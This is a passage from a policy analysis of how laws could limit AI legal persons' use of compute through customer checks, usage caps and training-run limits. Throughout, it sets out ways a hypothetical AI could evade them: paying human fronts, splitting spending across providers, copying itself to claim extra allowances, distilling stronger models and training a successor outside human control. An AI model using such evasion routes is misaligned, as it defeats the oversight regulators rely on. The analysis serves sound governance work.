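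A law on AIs renting compute would have to make providers ask whether a customer is an AI. The 2024 American proposal had no category for AI customers. It defined a customer as "any individual or entity" that contracts with a provider, where an individual was a natural person and an entity was a partnership, company or other organisation. An AI legal person is clearly not a natural person, and a court might not call it an organisation.

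The proposal's definition of a beneficial owner causes a worse problem, because it covers only individuals. Suppose an AI legal person owns every share in Northgate, which has one human director. The AI wouldn't count as a beneficial owner, so the provider would probably record the director as the person in control, even if she did whatever the AI told her. Egan and Heim's scheme uses the same definition and would have the same gap.

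A legislature could easily add AI legal persons to the list of possible owners. But like the export rule's parent-company test, this would miss an AI that owned no shares. If the AI paid a human to set up a company for it, all the documents would be genuine and name only the human.

Account activity may not help a provider much in identifying the customer, because AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) already buy services for their users. A biologist's agent might rent ten chips to analyse her data, or an AI might pay the same biologist to rent ten chips for its own use. In both cases the account is in her name, the bill goes to her card and software sends the commands. The cases differ in who decides what the chips do and who benefits, and the provider can't learn either by checking her passport.

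A provider could ask the biologist to declare that she isn't renting on behalf of an AI. This would deter some people, especially if lying were a crime. Prosecutors could also use the declaration against her later if they found the payments from the AI. But the declaration would be hard to apply to a company that lets an AI make most of its decisions. The law would have to say how much a human must decide for the company not to count as a front.

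### Identifiers for AIs

An honest AI would need a way to identify itself. A government could give each AI legal person an entry in a public register and a secret digital key. When the AI opened an account, the provider would send it a message, the AI would sign it with the key, and the provider would check the signature against the register. The entry could also name a human or company that had agreed to take responsibility for the AI.

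A key is much easier to share than a photo passport. An AI could give its key to a copy of itself or sell it to another AI. The register could instead hold a fingerprint of the AI's weights, a short code calculated from them. But any further training would change the code, and to check the code the provider would have to inspect the weights, which cloud companies generally avoid doing.

The identifier would also only work if AIs chose to show it. If humans didn't need one, an AI could leave it out and pass as a human customer. To prevent this, the law would have to make every customer prove that it was either a registered AI or a human, including people who only wanted to rent one chip for an afternoon.

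Most AIs would have good reason to register honestly if registered AIs could rent compute freely and any AI caught using a human's name lost its savings. A very tight limit on registered AIs' compute would make hiding far more attractive, so it could leave providers and governments knowing less about what AIs were doing.

### Payments and small providers

Payments may give a provider another clue, since a bank has usually checked the payer already. Under the American proposal, providers would have collected card and account numbers for this kind of purpose. If AIs could open bank accounts in their own names, their banks would know that they were AIs and could tell the provider. Keeping AIs out of the banking system, as the AI Frontiers commentary suggests, would remove that clue and encourage AIs to borrow somebody's card or pay in cryptocurrency.

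The proposal covered cryptocurrency by asking for the customer's wallet address, which shows where the money came from but not who controls the wallet. India's directions require cryptocurrency exchanges and wallet companies to keep KYC records for five years. Those records help if an AI bought its coins from one of these companies, but they help less if someone paid the AI directly for its work.

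Some providers also have little commercial reason to ask who a customer is. Egan and Heim point out that a cloud company may already investigate a very large customer to make sure it will get paid. A company that rents out a few chips by the hour, with payment in advance, doesn't have this worry, and neither does someone who rents a server from a large provider and sublets it. Unless the law makes providers responsible for their resellers, as the American proposal would have done, an AI could choose the seller that asks the fewest questions.

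Stricter checks would stop some AIs at these smaller sellers. Requiring a video call with a passport holder, for example, might stop an AI that could easily fill in a form with a name and an email address. But the AI could pay a person to make the call instead of forging a passport or faking a face. Banks have a similar problem with people who open accounts for criminals. Hiring a new person for every account would be more expensive and riskier for the AI, particularly if that person could go to prison. Adding this expense and risk may be the most that identity checks can achieve at small scale.

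### What banking suggests

According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements for banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. A KYC law for cloud companies would probably also need an early penalty, and officials who understood data centres well enough to notice a violation.

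Bank customers adapted as well. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in one day, so people split larger sums across several days or accounts. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime. People also hid behind shell companies, which have no real business and exist to conceal their owners.

An AI could stay below a compute threshold by structuring, which means splitting its spending among providers. If thorough checks began at $50 million of compute and an AI spent $60 million in equal parts at ten providers, each provider would see only 12% of the threshold, well below Egan and Heim's first warning at 50%. As with the export rule's threshold, splitting would suit separate copies of the AI better than a single large training run.

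Providers could compare their customer lists to find such cases. Egan and Heim mention a technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. The companies would need legal advice first, since American competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other. The comparison would fail if the AI used a different person to open each of its ten accounts, unless the companies matched something else, such as the source of the money.

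Egan and Heim cite a LexisNexis Risk Solutions estimate that financial companies spent $40.7 billion on compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The US figure is nearly 180 times the $229 million that the 2024 federal budget gave the main American enforcement agency. LexisNexis sells compliance services and may not be neutral. More importantly, spending and the number of reports don't measure how much money laundering the banking system's rules prevent. Banking provides good evidence that penalties make companies comply, but much weaker evidence that compliance stops determined criminals.

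Customers for frontier training runs are easier to check than bank customers because very few can afford such a run. Egan and Heim suggest that a government team could investigate some of them itself, which it could never do for everyone who has a bank account or rents a server.

### Who would bear the costs?

Thorough checks on the largest customers would cost little compared with what they spend. Even a $100,000 investigation would add 0.2% to a $50 million contract. For a small customer, though, a $10 identity check would cost more than renting an H100 for three hours at October's index price, and many people rent for less time than that. A provider could spread the cost over a customer's later rentals, but a student or a hobbyist might not come back.

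Checking every customer also means collecting a lot of information about innocent people. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, said the 2022 directions would "undermine user privacy and information security", according to Global Voices' *India pushes for storage of private data using technology built for anonymity* (2022). Five years of names, addresses and internet records would be useful to hackers and to a government that wanted to watch its critics.

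Heim and colleagues think the privacy problem is manageable if the rules apply only to frontier AI, because those customers are companies and privacy law mainly protects people. AI legal persons might also have little privacy to lose, since Salib and Goldstein would deny them a broad right to it. But to find small AI tenants, a provider would have to check its human customers too, which would reduce those customers' privacy.

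Some business would probably move abroad. NetChoice, a trade group representing Amazon and Google, told the Commerce Department in 2024 that its proposal was too burdensome and might help foreign competitors. Cloud companies also argued, according to The Record, that sophisticated customers would fool them with fake identities. The industry had an interest in avoiding the rule, but India's experience gives some support to NetChoice's complaint. Foreign providers planned to remove servers from India after the 2022 directions, and India Briefing's *Why Are Industry Players Unhappy with India’s New Cybersecurity Directives?* describes the extra three months as a response to this.

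Banks can't escape as easily, because governments coordinate their rules through the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989. It publishes lists of countries with weak safeguards and asks its members to examine customers from those countries more closely. Egan and Heim would like a similar organisation for compute. They would begin with diplomacy, but the United States could later threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused to require customer checks. That threat would be strongest against countries that wanted to build large data centres, and would matter much less to someone renting out a few hundred chips already in the country. An AI might need only that many to keep running.

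## How would a cap on compute use work?

A usage cap would limit how much compute an AI legal person could use, whoever owned the chips, so renting would not avoid it. The law could cap the number of chips an AI held at any moment, the amount of computation it did in a year, or the money it spent. A single cloud company could measure any of these fairly easily. Measuring them gets much harder when an AI uses several companies, or copies itself and claims an allowance for each copy. No government appears to have tried such a cap. The nearest precedent is a set of American chip quotas from January 2025, which the government dropped before exporters had to comply.

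### Chips, calculation or money

Suppose the cap is 12,000,000 TPP, the threshold in the November 2026 export rule. Dividing TPP by the bit length gives the speed, here for the 16-bit numbers often used in AI training:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second = 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second

As noted earlier, that is about 760 H100s. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of their top speed. In a year they would do:

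7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Renting them for the year would cost about $18 million at October's index price. These three numbers measure the same cluster, but they would allow quite different things if used as legal limits.

| | Capacity cap | Calculation cap | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the example | 12,000,000 TPP at any moment | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP a year | $18 million a year |
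| Who measures | The cloud provider | The cloud provider, or a meter in the chip | The provider and the AI's bank |
| Records | Which machines each customer has | Chip-hours on the customer's bill | Invoices and payments |
| At the limit | The provider refuses to add chips | The provider slows or stops the work | The provider or bank refuses the next order |
| Main gap | Long use of a permitted cluster | Short use of a huge cluster | Falling prices and payment in kind |

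A capacity cap is the simplest kind, because a provider always knows how many chips a customer has. It would stop an AI from using a huge cluster to finish a job quickly. But an AI that kept its 760 H100s for four years could do 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP without breaking the limit. It could also get twice as many operations out of the same allowance by switching to 8-bit numbers, because a chip that does twice as many operations per second at half the bit length has the same TPP.

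A calculation cap would limit an AI's total computation but still let it use the whole amount quickly. An AI could rent 76,000 H100s and train a new model in less than four days, using up its year's allowance. If the cap applied to calendar years, an AI could also save one year's allowance for December, continue with the next year's in January, and put 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP into a single training run. Counting use over the previous 12 months would prevent that.

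Providers bill for chip-hours and don't normally know how much calculation the chips do. The example comes to about 6.6 million H100-hours. An AI with better software might run the chips at 60% of full speed and get 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP from the same hours. Providers could assume that every chip always runs at full speed. This would avoid undercounting, but it would count calculation the AI never did toward its cap.

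The law would also have to specify what happens to an AI that uses up its allowance. If that happened in October and the provider stopped its chips, the AI would be switched off until January. It would be better to slow the AI down as it approached the limit, or to reserve part of the allowance for keeping it running.

The main advantage of a spending cap is that it covers bought model output. A customer who buys answers holds no chips and usually can't tell how much computation each answer took, but does get a bill. However, the amount of compute a fixed sum buys changes with prices. At October's median advertised price, $18 million would rent only about 580 H100s for a year. A friendly provider could also charge far too little, or accept work instead of money. The law would have to value such deals at market prices, as tax authorities do when one branch of a company sells to another.

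A fixed spending cap would also loosen every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips provide about 1.3 times as many FLOP per dollar each year. The price of model output has fallen much faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, $18 million would buy next year what costs $90–180 million today. Yet $18 million would still be a small sum for a frontier developer. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $18 million every four hours.

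### Adding up across providers

An AI could stay below the cap at each provider by splitting its rentals among several, as it could with the export rule's threshold. To stop this, providers would need a shared register. Before renting chips to an AI, a provider would check how much of the AI's allowance remained and reserve the amount it was about to supply. Under a cap of 760 H100s, an AI already renting 700 could rent only 60 more from the next provider.

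The register would need frequent updates, because customers can rent chips by the hour. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have governments update their lists of large chip clusters at least every 90 days. That is frequent enough for tracking buildings full of chips, but if providers reported their customers that slowly, an AI could rent its 76,000 H100s for four days and return them well before anyone added up the total.

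Chips that an AI owned would be even harder to count, because no provider would meter them. This is a good argument for combining a cap with an ownership ban, since providers would then meter nearly all of an AI's compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) similarly proposes, for AI chips in general, that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and promote cloud access instead, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres that inspectors can find.

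### The quotas of the AI Diffusion Rule

The American quotas relied on asking the buyer, a simpler method than keeping a live register. They were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), and applied mainly to countries that were neither close American allies nor under an arms embargo.

A buyer in one of these countries could receive chips totalling 26,900,000 TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year without a licence. The limit applied to the buyer's total from all sellers, so the buyer had to certify to each seller that the new order wouldn't put it over the limit. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days of shipping, and the buyer had to tell BIS when it reached the limit. BIS could therefore add up the orders, but a buyer who lied might have the chips before anyone noticed.

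Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a national quota of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS could double this quota for governments that promised to protect the chips. Data-centre companies that passed a security review each got a separate quota in each country, which was set to rise from 633,000,000 TPP in early 2025 (roughly 40,000 H100s) to 5,064,000,000 TPP in 2027 (roughly 320,000). BIS chose these figures to keep each company about 12 months behind the cluster sizes needed for the most advanced models.

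The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its published FAQ that once a company had its own quota, its chips no longer counted against the country's. Each company that qualified therefore increased the total the country could have. An allowance for each AI would have the same weakness, but the total could grow faster because an AI can copy itself much faster than a company can build a data centre and pass a security review.

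The quotas also counted chips against their owners. A buyer that used its full allowance of 26,900,000 TPP in each of three years would have ended up with about 5,100 H100s, and could have used them as much as it liked. A company that rented chips had no quota of its own, though other parts of the rule restricted some rentals for very large training runs. A legislature could keep the certificates under a usage cap, but it would have to count the compute that renters use.

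The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, that it would drop the rule. The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Morrison Foerster mention protests from industry and American allies, and report that BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026. We can't tell from this whether the counting would have worked. A cap on AI legal persons would upset fewer governments, but cloud companies would still have a commercial reason to oppose it.

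### Who gets an allowance?

Copying would defeat a cap as easily as it would defeat a threshold like the export rule's. If every copy of an AI had its own allowance, a hundred copies could together hold 100 times the cap. In the example, that is 1.2 billion TPP, or 76,000 H100s, which could do 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year without any copy breaking the law. Copying is easy. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models (those anyone can download) take up around one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours.

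One answer is for the register to divide an AI's allowance among its copies, so 100 copies would get 7.6 H100s each. This works well if the AI reports its copies, but an unreported copy could register as a new AI and get a full allowance. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to deny AIs a right to reproduce has the same difficulty, because someone still has to find the copies.

The law could instead give one allowance to each model, shared by every AI that runs on the same weights. But a little further training changes the weights, so the law would have to say when an altered copy becomes a new model. Counting every altered copy as the same model would be unfair to AIs that have different owners and goals. If a thousand of them started from the same open model, they would share one allowance, and each would get less than one chip.

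An allowance per developer would be easier to administer, because few companies make frontier models. Each developer would divide its allowance among the AIs it had made. But a developer may have no power over an AI that has become a legal person, and a company that publishes its models' weights doesn't know who is running them. An AI would also still depend on its developer for the compute it needs to run. An AI that trained a successor would itself become a developer and could ask for its own allowance.

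An allowance per controlling party fits the danger best, because a hundred AIs acting as one are more worrying than a hundred competing with each other. It would count together the compute used by all the AIs that one AI, person or company directs. The Diffusion Rule did something similar for its most trusted companies. They could place at most 25% of their compute outside the United States and its close allies, and at most 7% in any one country outside that group. The rule counted a company's parents and subsidiaries together.

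Two copies of an AI have the same weights and probably much the same goals, so they may make compatible plans without direction from each other or anyone else. A court that looked for messages or a shared bank account might find neither.

The most workable rule is probably to presume that copies of the same model share one allowance, and let them apply for separate ones if they can show that they act independently. As a backstop, a country could also limit the total compute used by all its AI legal persons. A quota of 790,000,000 TPP, for instance, would allow 65 AIs at the full cap, and further copies would only compete for the same chips. A national quota would be hard on honest latecomers, though, if the first few AIs used all of it.

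### Aguirre's caps

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute has proposed caps that don't require anyone to define a person. He wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, suggests limiting the computation behind any AI output to 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which an AI runs to 10^20 FLOP per second. That speed is about 100,000 H100s running at full speed, or 133 times the capacity cap in the example.

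The essay's *Appendixes* explain how to count the compute behind an output. The count covers every calculation that could have changed the output, including the training of the model and the work of any other AI that contributed. If 100 copies work together on one design, all their calculation counts towards the same limit, but it doesn't if they work on unrelated things. The total for a model trained on a larger model's answers also includes the larger model's total, so an AI couldn't cut its count by learning from a bigger system.

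This tracing rule neatly avoids the copying problem, but it would be hard to adapt to a yearly allowance. If a model took 10^26 FLOP to train, buying a single answer from it would use more than ten times the yearly cap in the example, so the law would have to divide the training compute among all the model's customers. The tracing also stops where a human has significantly changed the input, so an AI with money could get around the cap by paying people to edit what its copies sent each other.

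Aguirre would build the meter into the hardware. A chip would have a licence for a certain amount of calculation and would need permission to do more. Clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, slightly faster than the one in the example, would regularly report to a remote "governor" and need its permission to continue. The meter would work on chips an AI owned as well as on rented ones, and it wouldn't depend on the cloud company being honest. Aguirre thinks the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version, but Barnett says monitoring mechanisms still have to advance beyond prototypes and be able to withstand attacks by governments.

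### Caps in draft treaties

Some people want compute limits as part of an international halt to AI development. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft that borrows principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's much more detailed 2025 draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and keeps every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored site.

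The small cluster size is meant to make secret training too slow to be practical. At 40% of top speed, 16 H100s would need five years to do 10^24 FLOP. The AI in the example, with 760 H100s, would need 39 days. Its cap looks low compared with what OpenAI uses but is far too high by MIRI's standards.

Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty has several rules to prevent evasion. Its definition of a cluster includes limits on both speed and total memory, and machines count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough links or work on the same job. Governments may not split up chips to get below the limits, and a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. A law on AIs that rent compute could use most of these rules, but it would have to add an allowance for each user. The treaty restricts unmonitored clusters and large training runs, and sets no limit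 on how many monitored chips one party may use to run existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't yet exist.

### What happens as algorithms improve?

The most serious objection to any fixed cap is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so the same allowance can train a more capable model every year. How quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an older estimate of 2 to 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed halves every two months.

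The obvious response is to lower the cap over time. The table shows how many H100s the AI in the example could keep if the law lowered its cap just fast enough to stop the models it could train from becoming more capable.

| Yearly improvement | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 760 | 380 | 190 | 95 |
| 10 times | 760 | 76 | 7.6 | 0.8 |
| 50 times | 760 | 15 | 0.3 | Less than 0.01 |

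Changing a compute cap would be easier than enforcing a lower one. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the limits for 30 days in an emergency, but keeping them lower would require the agreement of the member governments on the executive council. Aguirre would let an international agency lower or raise his caps. Enforcing a lower limit would mean tracking smaller clusters, and Barnett warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea.

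A capped AI might not benefit fully from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If future advances are similar, a developer with a million chips will gain more from them than an AI with 760. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that used at most 10^18.

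Better training data probably matters a great deal as well, and an AI could buy some of it. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one. It kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with only 3% of the training compute. A capped AI could buy answers from a frontier model and train on them, if the seller allowed it. A capacity or calculation cap that counted only the chips the AI rented would miss most of the compute behind its new model.

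How fast the cap should fall, if at all, depends on its purpose. If the worry is that an AI will overtake everyone else, a fixed cap may be strict enough. The training compute of the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, and other developers get better algorithms too, so the AI would fall further behind even as it improved. BIS used similar reasoning when it set company quotas that rose over time but stayed a year behind the frontier. If the worry is that an AI will train a dangerous model, such as one that can design a biological weapon, it doesn't help that others have better models, and the cap has to fall as algorithms improve.

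A falling cap would also limit an AI legal person's ordinary work, even if it had done nothing wrong. Models are becoming more efficient to run, but perhaps not as quickly as the cap would fall. *The Price of Progress* estimates that algorithmic improvements make them around 3 times more efficient each year. If the cap fell tenfold each year while the compute needed for a given task fell threefold, the AI could do only about 30% as much work each year as the year before. By the third year it would have less than one H100, and Barnett notes that a frontier model needs a few chips to run. A cap low enough to stop the AI from training a dangerous successor could therefore also stop the AI itself from running.

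## Would limits on training runs do the job?

A limit on training runs would make it hard for an AI legal person to train a large model from scratch, but would do much less to stop it from improving an existing one. The limit would apply to both owned and rented chips. Unlike a falling cap on all compute, it would let an AI keep running. Several laws already single out large training runs. They require the developer to publish safety plans, report accidents or register, but none forbids a run because of its size.

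### Why an AI's training runs would matter

The main worry is that an AI would train a successor more capable than itself, with goals that no human chose. It could also train its own weights further, or build a narrower model, such as one for designing proteins, that no human had ordered or knew about.

Existing laws assume that a model and its developer are different parties. New York's law on frontier models, for example, lists among its dangers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". If an AI trained its own successor, the successor could obey its developer perfectly and still be outside any human's control.

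### Estimating the compute

A developer can estimate a run's training compute before it starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much again, which brings the total to 6. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs:

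6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The AI with 760 H100s in the previous section could do this in just under a year, for about $17 million in rent.

Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that part. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the training run.

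A regulator can check the estimate against the chip-hours on the cloud bill. At 40% of full speed, the 9 × 10^24 FLOP run takes 6.3 million H100-hours. If the bill shows 12 million, the developer either wasted nearly half of them or did a larger training run than it declared.

### The thresholds now in law

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the standard case for training thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More compute tends to produce more capable models, and regulators can measure it before anyone has trained or tested the model. But compute is a crude measure of risk, so they recommend it as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and not as the only basis for deciding what safety measures a developer must take.

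The laws mostly follow this approach.

| Law | Threshold | Position in December 2026 | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties have applied since August 2025 | Notifying the European Commission, testing, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In effect since January 2026 | Publishing information about new models and reporting incidents, plus a safety framework for large developers |
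| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California, plus registration for large developers |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | A bill, sent to committee in July 2026 | Safety frameworks and outside audits for large developers |

The 9 × 10^24 run is just below the EU's threshold and far below the American ones. Under the EU's law, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though its developer can try to rebut this.

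The California definition, reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). New York's governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned the state's law with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models.

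New York comes closest to requiring permission. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but doesn't describe the planned run. The listed requirements don't include an official review of whether the run is safe. Registration has opened, and on 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

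An AI legal person could train a frontier model, such as its own successor, under this law with very few duties. Suppose it earned $400 million a year and spent about $380 million renting H100s for a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It would earn too little to count as a large developer, so it wouldn't have to register or publish a safety framework. It would have to publish a report about the model only if it made the model available to others. Otherwise, its main duties would be to report serious incidents and not to mislead anyone about catastrophic risks. The fines listed in the law apply only to large developers.

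The law may not even cover the AI, because its definition of a "person" lists individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations, and a court might decide that an AI is none of these. The EU's law refers to any "natural or legal person", which would include an AI that European law recognised as a person. But it mainly covers those who put a model on the market, so an AI training a model for its own use might still fall outside it.

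### Bills that would go further

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make a developer's duties depend on money as well as compute. To count as a large developer, a company would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds and the 10^26 compute threshold, but not lower them. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid burdening small companies as compute gets cheaper. A rule meant to keep AIs from training dangerous models should instead let the department lower the compute threshold, since developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute.

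A New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would let a state office limit the compute that developers use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general could also ask a court to halt dangerous activities. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that lawmakers introduced it at the end of October. The bill covers only companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years. At October's index price, $1 billion would rent enough H100s for about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so an AI could go well past the 10^26 threshold without coming under the bill.

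Members of Congress have also proposed emergency powers. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). On 19 November, three representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would include authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). They have not yet published the bill itself. These emergency powers help only if officials already know about the model.

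### What a ban or a licence would add

A limit on training runs would make it illegal for an AI legal person to start a run above a certain size. A cloud provider that knew about the run would have a reason to refuse it, and a court could stop it halfway without waiting for evidence of harm. The limit would also cover an AI that meant to keep the model to itself.

A licensing rule would forbid the same runs unless a regulator approved them first. The AI might have to declare the number of parameters and tokens, the data, the purpose, where it would store the weights and which human would be responsible. The regulator could approve the run in stages, for example by requiring tests after each quarter of the planned compute. This would put into practice Salib and Goldstein's suggestion that AIs should not improve their own abilities without human oversight.

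Either rule would have to cover commissioned training, since otherwise an AI could pay a human company to do the run. California's and New York's definitions already include someone who "initiated the training" of a model, which might cover an AI that ordered and paid for the training.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for ordinary developers, whose customers, employees and shareholders can hold them to published promises. It is weaker for an AI legal person, which might have none of these. A ban that applied only to AIs would also be much less disruptive than a general one, because universities, start-ups and existing AI companies could carry on as before.

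But a ban would use compute for more than the filtering that Heim and Koessler had in mind. If a filter flags a harmless model, the developer does some extra paperwork, whereas a ban would stop the work altogether. A dangerous model below the threshold is a problem under either rule, and there are at least four ways to make one.

### Reinforcement learning

After the main training run, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and further training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This can add a lot of ability with little compute.

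DeepSeek made R1-Zero, for example, by giving its V3 base model reinforcement learning on 512 chips for 198 hours, or about 101,000 chip-hours. That was less than 4% of the roughly 2.8 million chip-hours used to train the base model. In DeepSeek's first report, in January 2025, the model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

The American laws already count reinforcement learning towards the total, but DeepSeek's total was still near 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Lawmakers could add a separate, much lower limit for training after the main run. If the chips ran at 40% of full speed, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have taken about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so it would only just have exceeded a limit of 10^23.

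Lawmakers would also have to decide which calculations count toward the limit. Generating an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes another 6. An AI would generate many attempts while working for paying customers. If the law treated generating those attempts as running the model, only the learning would count as training.

### Fine-tuning a model that anyone can download

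An AI could skip the main training run by downloading an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions with worked solutions. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. Renting the chips for that long would cost $19 at October's index price. Even at full speed, they could do only 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP in that time, one four-millionth of the American threshold.

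Fine-tuning on so few examples seems to work mainly by drawing out abilities that the model already has. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the same 1,000 examples did not improve a much smaller Qwen model with half a billion parameters. What an AI could achieve by fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on which models other people publish.

One answer is to count the compute that went into the original model. California's and New York's laws do this when they define a frontier model, but they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute themselves. An AI that downloaded a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and spent $19 training it further would apparently not be a frontier developer. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its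 developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. For the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model, the threshold would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A law about AI legal persons could drop these conditions and require a licence for any further training of a model whose total training compute, including everyone's earlier work, was above the threshold. This would also cover self-improvement, because an AI capable enough to worry about would probably be above the threshold already, and its own weights are the most convenient starting point it has. If the law limited only single runs, the AI could keep improving itself in small steps that never came near the limit.

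This rule would be very difficult to enforce, because seven H100-hours is so small a rental that a provider would have no reason to notice it. The rule could still deter an AI with a lot to lose if investigators later found the altered weights.

### Learning from a stronger model

An AI could get around a training limit by buying a stronger model's answers and training on them, which is called distillation. It could get around a usage cap the same way.

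Suppose a frontier model uses a trillion parameters for each token and writes 10 billion tokens of worked solutions. Generating them takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and training a model with 100 billion parameters on them takes another 6 × 10^21. If the solutions cost $10 per million tokens, the AI would pay $100,000 for them. The frontier model's original training might have taken 10^26 FLOP or more, but this wouldn't count towards the new model's total unless the law required it.

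Studies disagree about how well distillation works compared with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes distilling a large model's reasoning as cheaper and notably more effective for smaller models. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) likewise reports that reinforcement learning cost much more and usually gave worse results at the sizes it considered. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found the opposite on models of up to 32 billion parameters. At the largest size, one model trained with reinforcement learning beat the distilled model, but another underperformed, possibly because its practice questions were too easy.

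Controlling the sale of model outputs would be more useful if distillation works better than reinforcement learning, because an AI would then need a stronger model to learn from, and the companies selling access could refuse. If reinforcement learning works as well, the AI would not need those companies.

An early version of New York's bill, posted on the New York State Senate website, extended its definition of frontier models to any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model above the threshold. The amended law has no such clause. Restoring the clause would help against an AI whose purchases were on record, but a court would have to decide how much copying counts, because many ordinary datasets now contain some AI-written text.

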